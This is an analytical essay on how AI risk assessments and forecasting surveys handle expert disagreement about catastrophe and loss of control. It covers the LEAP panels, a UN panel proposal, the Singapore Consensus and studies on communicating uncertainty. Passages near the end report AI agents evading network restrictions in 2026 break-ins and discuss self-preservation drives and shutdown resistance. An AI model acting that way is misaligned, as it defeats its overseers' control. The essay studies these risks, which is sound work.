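Forecasters can justify a probability with records of similar events, as car insurers do with accidents, but human extinction has no such record. People have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these are no guide to whether developers will lose control of a superintelligent system. A reliable theory could take the place of a record. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity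 because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with their size. AI researchers have nothing comparable, so they must rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the more worried AI specialists and the least worried superforecasters still differed by at least a factor of 100 after months of trying to persuade each other.

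A forecaster can have a good record on other questions and still greatly overstate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. But the two differ only on rare events, which affect their scores so little that luck hides the difference. Under a common scoring rule, they would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of coming out ahead. This assumes that they answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, the number would be nearer a hundred thousand by a rough estimate, which is still far more than anyone could check.

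Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or make forecasts about it, and some scoring rules penalize forecasters much more for dismissing a rare event that happens than for overestimating the chance of one that doesn't. Pooling estimates cannot correct a bias that most of the experts share. However, the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI progress on the questions with known answers, though this doesn't show that they underestimated the danger.

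Part of the objection is about democracy. A government that bans companies from releasing their models openly should be able to justify the ban to the people who lose by it, and an expert's hunch is a weak justification. Officials can also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, who then led the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would call that optimistic only if the figure were about a thousand times lower.

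Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers make those claims clearer. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and reasonably asks by how much. Similarly, a government that refuses to pay 3 units to avoid a loss of 100 is acting as if the risk were below 3%, even if it never mentions a probability.

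Hickman also thinks changes in the estimates are informative. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and an AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first might move to one in a thousand, while the second might move only to 10.2% because they had expected such an attack. Over time, observers can see who keeps being surprised. In her main real example, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened. This example is less relevant because wars have many precedents, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

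The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of test scores and economic effects, and ask forecasters to explain their reasoning. Hickman cares less about the exact distribution of estimates than about identifying the warning signs of a catastrophe. An international report could include both kinds of information without giving a probability of extinction.

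Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly against printing one pooled probability of extinction as a scientific finding. Their case against printing the separate estimates is weaker, because a minister should know if the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Requiring this of every policy would exclude the measure in the worked example if its only benefit were reducing the risk, even though 60% of the panel put the risk high enough to justify it.

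### Two-thirds votes and footnotes

Even if a report gives probabilities, someone must have the final say on its wording. While governments were negotiating the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested letting governments vote on its report without giving any of them a veto. They made the suggestion in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford.

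Under one proposal, 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft a report each year, and a council of 40 states would approve it. The experts would be expected to include "all credible positions", which would help them finish a single report and show readers where the uncertainty lay. The council would aim for consensus, but a two-thirds majority could approve or change the text. Any state that disagreed could add a footnote, similar to a reservation to a treaty.

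This would protect the report from the kind of deletion that Robert Stavins complained about at the IPCC, where one or two countries could remove a sentence. If all 40 states voted, it would take 27 to remove a sentence and 14 to block the whole report. A government could still record its objection to a finding, but the finding would remain in the text. The vote would also be quicker than the IPCC's search for consensus, which Morse and colleagues thought was too slow for an annual report on AI.

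However, 27 governments could also overrule the scientists. Unlike IPCC custom, the Oxford plan does not let authors reject unscientific amendments, and it lets governments add footnotes but not individual experts. Councils representing industry and civil society could also add footnotes, but only if all their members agreed, so a minority within either council could not record its dissent this way. A government's footnote may also reflect its interests more than the evidence. And the experts would have to decide which positions are credible, much as IPCC authors have to decide which views have significant support.

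Governments did not adopt this plan. The UN General Assembly hears from the panel's co-chairs up to twice a year and can give its views, but no council of states approves or amends the report. Governments did approve the panel's 40 experts, by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel is therefore safer from political editing than it would have been under the Oxford plan, but governments have not endorsed its findings.

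### One negotiated report and one independent report

Another proposal would have given governments a report to negotiate and left scientists free to write their own. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, developed it from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held with the Oxford initiative. They concluded that no single process could meet every need. A report that involves all countries will be slow, and one that covers everything those countries care about will lose focus. If the writers rely on peer-reviewed research, they will miss the newest information, much of which AI companies keep private.

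They recommended that the UN produce a broad report on the benefits and risks of AI every few years, with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC. A separate organisation would publish an annual report on the risks of the most advanced systems. Independent academics would control the text, so they could include forecasts and scenarios that governments might otherwise fight over. The UN could formally request the annual report as a source for its own report, but neither group would have to wait for the other.

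Pouget and her or his many co-authors considered three hosts for the independent report:

| Possible host | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The network of national AI safety institutes | Technical knowledge and close contact with AI companies | Few member countries, and at the time no Chinese institute |
| The OECD | Long experience of producing expert reports every year | Its 38 members are mostly wealthy and aligned with the West |
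| The International Science Council, a non-governmental body | Less geopolitical baggage | Much of its funding comes project by project |

The two-report plan deals well with the conflict between speed and political support. Scientists could describe a split over loss of control without any government's permission, while governments would have a text they had helped write and could not easily disown. But the plan does not settle what a minister should do if the reports conflict. A company could quote a mild sentence from the negotiated report against a newer and more worrying one from the scientists. Pouget and colleagues also admit that an IPCC for AI may be too ambitious, since later bodies modelled on the IPCC have not had the same influence.

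Two reports now exist, but scientists control both. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process within the UN could dilute the discussion of AI risks and would lack the political support that comes from involving governments. The discussion has not clearly been diluted, because the UN panel sounded more worried about current systems than the International AI Safety Report had. Political support is still a concern. No government has negotiated the wording of either report, so any government can easily disown them.

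### Agreement on research in Singapore

Scientists can also seek agreement on what to study without agreeing on how large the risk is. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. A committee that included Bengio had drafted a list, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and other sources, and the organisers revised it after several rounds of comments. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the resulting paper, covers research on assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. It excludes policy research.

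Its section on loss of control records "a lack of expert consensus" on the likelihood, quotes the three camps from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and treats this split as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk. It mentions Delphi among several techniques that other industries often use but AI researchers have not widely adopted. People who find loss of control implausible and people who expect it could both support that work, since each group would expect the results to prove it right.

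Rival companies and countries can support much of it too. The document compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information. A reliable test for dangerous behaviour gives little advantage to whoever invents it, and an accident anywhere can damage the whole industry.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The contributors, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, reported a "high level of expert agreement on research priorities". They moved research on how society can prepare for AI failures and misuse, which the 2025 edition had covered under control, into its own section because incidents had become more common.

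They also made the research on loss of control more specific. Researchers can now measure whether a system has some of the abilities that might lead to it, such as copying itself or resisting a shutdown. The contributors still describe assessing this risk as more prediction than empirical science. But the section has dropped its statement that experts lack a consensus on the likelihood. It now refers to "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems could soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace, without indicating how many scientists share these fears or why others might not. Between 2025 and 2026, the summary of the International AI Safety Report lost its account of the disagreement in the same way.

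An agreed research agenda helps research funders, but a government also has to decide what to do before the results arrive. The 2026 edition covers subjects from child safety to biological weapons, so an official with a limited budget would still have to choose among them. People who attend a conference on AI safety probably take AI's risks more seriously than most AI researchers do, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks. Neither edition mentions a vote or dissent notes when describing how the organisers reached the final text. A participant who thought the list gave too much weight to loss of control could comment on the drafts, but readers would not learn of the objection.

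## What AI experts disagree about, and by how much

Most AI researchers never attend a safety conference, so surveys are a better guide to what the field as a whole thinks. The largest came from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned authors of papers at leading machine-learning conferences and published the answers of 2,778 of them in 2024. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, such as human extinction, was about 5%. But roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

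Well-known researchers differ even more in public. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who considers it effectively zero. The split that the International AI Safety Report describes is real and extends beyond a few outliers.

The AI Impacts survey is now mostly of historical interest. Its respondents' median forecast was that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they had not seen AI agents work for hours without help. Researchers have since asked more precise questions.

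### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the ninth of the institute's standing panel, LEAP. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. It asked for separate answers under two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the other, it progresses rapidly and by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

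With slow progress, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises about twelvefold. These are medians, so they don't show how high the most worried experts' estimates were.

Another large study from this period, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used a Delphi exercise to compare AI risks with one another. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech told them to assume "business as usual", meaning that governments and organisations take no extra precautions against AI. The experts judged dangerous capabilities,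 competitive dynamics and weaponisation to be the most severe risks, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The "business as usual" assumption usefully prevents disagreements that arise only because experts expect different laws. But a minister would also want to know how much the experts disagree, and MIT FutureTech's chart shows only the average number of points for each level. An average of 10 points for catastrophe could mean that every expert gave it 10, or that a tenth of them gave it 100 and the rest gave it 0.

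### Different events, different numbers

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the groups were estimating different things. The table compares median answers from four projects, including the institute's 2022 tournament and a 2023 project that brought sceptics and worried experts together.

| Event caused by AI | Period | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 62% |
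| The same | By 2050 | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 70% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| The same | By 2100 | AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | 12% |
| The same | By 2100 | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | About 2% |
| An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | Long run | Researchers in the AI Impacts survey | About 5% |
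| Extinction or permanent collapse | By 2100 | Worried experts, 2023 | 20% |
| The same | By 2100 | Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% |

An AI error that crashed several aircraft would count in the first row but fall far below the threshold in the last. People can mean different events by "catastrophic". In the MIT study, it can include financial losses above $100 billion, which count as a smaller harm event in the LEAP survey.

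Timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI) have the same problem. The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system could meet Field's definition years before it was cheap enough to meet LEAP's.

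In an early LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, but mistakenly reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who was only 60% sure that progress would be slow might still answer 95% for slow progress, because nearly everyone would recognise it if it happened. The institute revised its report after readers objected, as comments under its *Introducing LEAP* show.

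### Expectations of AI progress

Some researchers fit the common assumption that those who fear AI expect it to advance quickly and those who don't fear it expect it to stall. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and they also tended to dismiss other safety concerns.

The pattern does not hold among forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. In the 2022 tournament, however, superforecasters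 were much less worried about catastrophe than AI specialists were.

The typical expert's own forecast was also very uncertain, with a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance that it would arrive by 2065, 26 years later.

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. Bengio and his colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting put it at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. The estimate, presumably the superforecasters', rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about what AI would be able to do, which researchers can test.

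### Why economists disagree

Economists offer a way to measure how much differing expectations of AI progress matter. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) invited 4,866 experts to complete a survey that took about eight hours. Although they paid $100 an hour, only 147 people (3%) finished it. They kept the 121 who met their criteria: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those who did not, but giving extra weight to the underrepresented groups hardly changed the results.

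The economists gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. On average, they put the chance of slow progress at 39%, moderate progress at 47% and rapid progress at 14%. But a quarter of them put the chance of slow progress at 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

Karger and his colleagues then divided up all the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth for the five years to 2030:

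| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% |
| Disagreement about growth within a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last figure is so small because the economists did not expect the scenarios to change growth much by 2030. Their median forecasts were 2.0% a year with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. A quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at about 7% or less, and a quarter put it at 20% or more. Moving from the lower figure to the higher would add less than 0.2 percentage points to expected growth. Their overall growth forecasts differed by much more, and the middle half ranged from 2% to 3%. In their written reasons, economists who agreed about AI disagreed about how quickly firms would adopt it and whether new jobs would replace the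 old ones.

The calculation probably understates disagreement about AI itself, because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. An economist who thinks slow progress is 60% likely and one who thinks it is 17% likely would differ by about a quarter of a percentage point on growth for that reason alone, but the calculation counts this as disagreement within a scenario. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people could imagine somewhat different AI abilities for the same scenario. Even so, economic questions would probably explain most of the disagreement.

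Tom Cunningham, an economist, had argued the reverse, that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the AI. He also looked at predictions from people in the industry who expect much faster change than almost anyone in this sample. Both findings could be right about the people they cover.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the study in a footnote and concludes that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". That conclusion goes too far, because the economists disagreed widely about how fast AI would advance, although this had little effect on their growth forecasts. The panel's main text also wrongly gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth by 2030. The economists forecast 1.2% for productivity growth from all causes, up from about 1% in 2025, so AI's contribution would be much smaller. The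 footnote describes the figure correctly.

A minister cannot learn from the study why experts disagree about losing control of AI, because it included no questions about that. A smaller project did include questions about catastrophe.

### What eight weeks of discussion changed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people or an economy of less than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result.

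The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 worried participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not estimate the gap in the field.

For eight weeks, the participants read background papers, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

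| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Persuasion accounted for little of even this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. These three had become more hopeful about how society would respond, and they might have done so without talking to the sceptics.

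Rosenberg and his colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups had not misunderstood each other, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But their estimates of the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by then differed by a factor of more than 160.

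Much of the disagreement was about timing and about how bad an outcome had to be to count. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the worried group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. A government planning for the next 20 years would still get very different advice from the two groups.

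The groups also disagreed about whether AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond to the danger. These disagreements reflected more general habits of thought. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried participants reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

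The 2026 LEAP survey again showed disagreement about how society would respond. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress would leave less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Forecasters also disagreed about when the United States, Britain or the EU would first block the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected a long wait thought that companies would restrain themselves, or that governments would regulate how people use AI systems rather than whether companies can release them.

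These answers make it harder to treat experts' risk estimates as purely scientific. An expert who thinks governments will act in time may give a low estimate. If a minister reads that estimate as a reason not to act, this would undermine the assumption behind it. A report could avoid this problem by asking experts for two estimates, one with new precautions and one without.

The sceptics did not think their forecasts justified inaction, and many considered those forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

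### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Field suspects that some researchers are unconcerned about AI because they don't know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, including these:

| Statement | Agreed |
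|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

Field sorts the answers into two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will work. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to try to preserve itself. The answers don't divide neatly, however. If 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, at least a fifth of the sample must believe both.

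He also asked respondents how well they knew some basic ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had either never heard of the term or knew nothing about it beyond the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, although the paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it at all.

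Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the link was weak for some questions. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also lead people to learn these concepts, since those already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

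An experiment within the survey gives a further reason for doubt. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, three with warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and then presented the nine statements again. Opinions hardly moved, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the 2023 project gave people weeks of argument, and their opinions also changed little. So although ignorance may explain why some engineers have never thought about losing control of AI, it doesn't explain why well-informed people still disagree.

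### Who counts as an expert

A survey's results can depend as much on who is invited as on what is asked. In Field's survey, safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.3 and industry staff 3.6. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, and with 50 of them the overall results would have shown far more concern.

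LEAP collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). They included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks, so more than half came from economics or policy. The economists and think tank staff may know more than engineers about how governments respond to a crisis and less about whether a model will resist correction. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a higher chance of catastrophe by 2100 than LEAP's experts did in 2026, even when LEAP's experts assumed rapid progress. The difference could reflect the change of experts as well as a change in the evidence.

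Forecasts can differ a lot depending on which experts are asked. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives the median forecast from the institute's experts that AI will use 7.4% of America's electricity by the end of 2030. The economists in the study by Karger and his colleagues forecast 4.0%, and reached 7.4% only when they assumed rapid progress. Neither group is obviously the right one to ask, because an engineer may understand the demand for computing better, while an economist may better understand how high prices would reduce it.

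On most economic questions, though, Karger and his colleagues found more disagreement within each profession than between professions, so replacing economists with AI staff would not have produced agreement.

Low response rates add to the difficulty. Field's survey had a response rate of 10%, which he says was similar to that of the AI Impacts survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a field is seriously worried about AI and that worried people are twice as likely to answer a survey about it. They would then make up 46% of the replies. Sceptics could instead be more likely to answer, so nobody can correct the figure without knowing why people didn't reply. An international report that printed "46% of experts" would give a false impression of precision. "Large numbers on both sides" would be safer, but would still tell readers more than "some experts".

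### Whether new evidence narrows the range

Evidence has brought forecasters somewhat closer on how important AI will be. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked LEAP panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

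Measurements of what agents can do have also settled some questions. In February 2026, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. On 8 May, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just over three hours. The median LEAP expert had expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Someone who still argues that agents are harmless because they can't work for long on their own is relying on old evidence.

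It is less clear that such results bring people closer to agreement about catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants which events before 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said they would take a real demonstration much more seriously than a theoretical argument. The worried participants would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one.

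The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. In their illustration, a fairly informative question might move a sceptic's estimate from 1% to about 3.4% if the answer was alarming, or to 0.4% if it was not. They also found questions whose answers would probably push the two groups further apart. Each group said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers had changed their minds, which suggests that people rely partly on people they trust.

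The break-ins by OpenAI's agents between May and July 2026 came close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. METR investigated the agents' behaviour in August, and Anthropic reported unintended actions by its own models in October.

Worried experts can fairly say that agents now get around restrictions outside the artificial experiments that critics used to dismiss, that more than one company has had this problem, and that Bengio and his colleagues' reassurance about current systems was out of date within months. But the incidents don't show that agents would try to escape human control permanently, or that they would succeed. They also give no basis for choosing between a 1% and a 20% chance of catastrophe.

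Sceptics can fairly reply that people stopped the OpenAI agents, and that METR's investigation and Anthropic's disclosure are the kind of scrutiny they expected. An agent that evades a network restriction has done much less than one that copies itself and resists being shut down. But the incidents at OpenAI went on for weeks, which weakens the sceptics' claim that monitoring catches misbehaviour promptly. Anyone whose low estimate depended on early detection should probably raise it a little.

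An expert who was already worried may hardly change their estimate after the incidents, because they expected something similar. The LEAP survey on catastrophe closed on 10 June, before the incidents had ended and before either report came out, so its medians cannot show how much the incidents changed anyone's mind. The institute could find out by asking the same people the same questions again.

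## How readers respond when experts disagree

Suppose a minister reads that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere between 0.1% and 20%. The minister might plan for the higher figure, ask why the experts differ, or conclude that nobody knows and turn to a problem with clearer answers. People who prefer to report only agreed findings worry about the last response. Psychologists have looked for it in dozens of experiments, mostly on subjects such as vaccines and the climate. Most of these experiments tested members of the public, and very few tested officials.

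### Climate negotiators in Paris

The best evidence on officials comes from the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues describe an experiment with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries who attended. Over half were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations.

Each policymaker first gave the probability of each of four levels of warming by 2100 if countries kept their current pledges: less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and more than 4°C. The interviewer then described one path for future emissions, showed what 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the four probabilities again. Everyone received the same predictions in one of three charts, chosen at random. One chart gave only the average and the range containing 90% of the predictions. Another added a dot for each model outside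 that range, and the last had a dot for every model.

Most policymakers gave the models less weight than their own earlier opinions. About 19% copied the forecast almost exactly and 61% moved towards it, while 18% did not move. Those who saw a dot for every model were more likely to move towards the forecast than those who saw only the range. The article charts this difference but gives no overall effect size. The policymakers rated all three charts as about equally credible, averaging 4.6 out of 7, so seeing how much the models differed did not make them trust the forecast less.

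This experiment comes closest to testing what would happen if a report printed each expert's estimate, and the result is encouraging. But the 30 models differed only in how much warming they projected. If half the dots had shown almost no danger and the other half a catastrophe, the policymakers might have reacted differently. The dots also gave no advantage for warming above 4°C. This weakens the case for using such a chart for AI, where officials most need to judge the extreme outcome.

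Negotiators stayed further from the forecast than other policymakers. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some of the resistance was also reasonable, since a policymaker who knows the models are disputed has reason to trust them less. The two answers are also not perfectly comparable, because only the first question left people free to guess what would happen to emissions after 2030.

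The researchers repeated the experiment with business students playing delegates in a simulated negotiation. (The article gives their number as 140 in one place and 113 in another.) The students began with similar beliefs, but 25% of them copied the forecast, and it made no difference which chart they saw. Someone who had tested only the students would have concluded that the format was unimportant. This is a reason for caution about the rest of the evidence, nearly all of which comes from people who do not make policy.

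### Ranges, gaps and conflicts

A report can express uncertainty about AI with a numerical range, such as "between 1% and 10%". It can also say that the evidence is incomplete, perhaps because nobody has tested a method on more capable systems, or that experts disagree, as the International AI Safety Report does on loss of control.

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, compared ways of communicating uncertainty across 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They called an effect negative if people believed the message less, found it less credible or became less willing to follow its advice. Statements that experts or studies conflicted had negative effects in 17 of the 48 publications reviewed and positive effects in none. Numerical ranges and probabilities never had a negative effect. Statements about gaps in knowledge had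 negative effects about as often as positive ones. Gustafson and Rice advised communicators to use numbers with confidence and to be cautious about mentioning conflict.

According to that advice, the International AI Safety Report describes loss of control in the riskiest way. But Gustafson and Rice counted statistically significant results without measuring the size of the effects, and many of the experiments used very small samples. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) measured the effects across 71 studies with 62,895 participants. It expressed each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

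| What the message contained | Effect on how uncertain people thought the matter was | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range or probability | 0.13 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| A statement that evidence is incomplete | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| A statement that experts or studies conflict | 0.41 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 |

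These effects on credibility and attitudes are tiny. With a d of −0.12, if one person who had read about a conflict and one who had not were chosen at random, the first would have the less favourable attitude about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Conflict also no longer looks like the most damaging kind of message, because ranges lowered attitudes slightly more, although the figure for ranges comes from only three results.

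Other studies have found similar results. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested 2,247 Americans with messages about climate change, labels on genetically modified food, and dangerous machinery. Most expressions of uncertainty had no significant effect. Statements of disagreement had some small negative effects, but only in the messages about climate change. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies, 23 of which had individually found no effect, and found no overall effect on trust in the speaker. But most of the studies used invented speakers, so they provide little evidence of how people would react to a real panel they already knew by reputation.

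Giving a range with a number can slightly lower people's trust in the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) pooled four experiments in which people read a statistic with or without its uncertainty. One version gave a figure of 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. A range like this lowered trust in the number, with a d of −0.15. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr et al., 2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in a survey experiment with 10,519 people. Trust in the number fell slightly, and trust in its source did not change. This small drop is hardly a problem, because people should trust a number a little less once they know it could be wrong.

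The highest value in that example's range is about 13 times the lowest. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of more than 100, and these experiments do not show whether people would still trust a source that reported such a wide range.

### Whether lower belief is a bad result

Several of the experiments in the 2020 review concerned the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Telling people that scientists disagreed about this claim made them doubt vaccines, which was harmful because the scientists did not really disagree. AI researchers do disagree about loss of control, so a minister who becomes less sure of a forecast after learning that many experts reject it has understood the report correctly.

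Gustafson and Rice left out experiments that measured only whether people understood a message correctly. Their review therefore shows how to keep readers persuaded, which is the right aim for a vaccination campaign but not for an assessment report. The figures from Guo and colleagues are more useful for a report. Statements of conflict made people feel more uncertain than the other kinds of message did, so readers evidently noticed the disagreement, and they hardly thought worse of the source.

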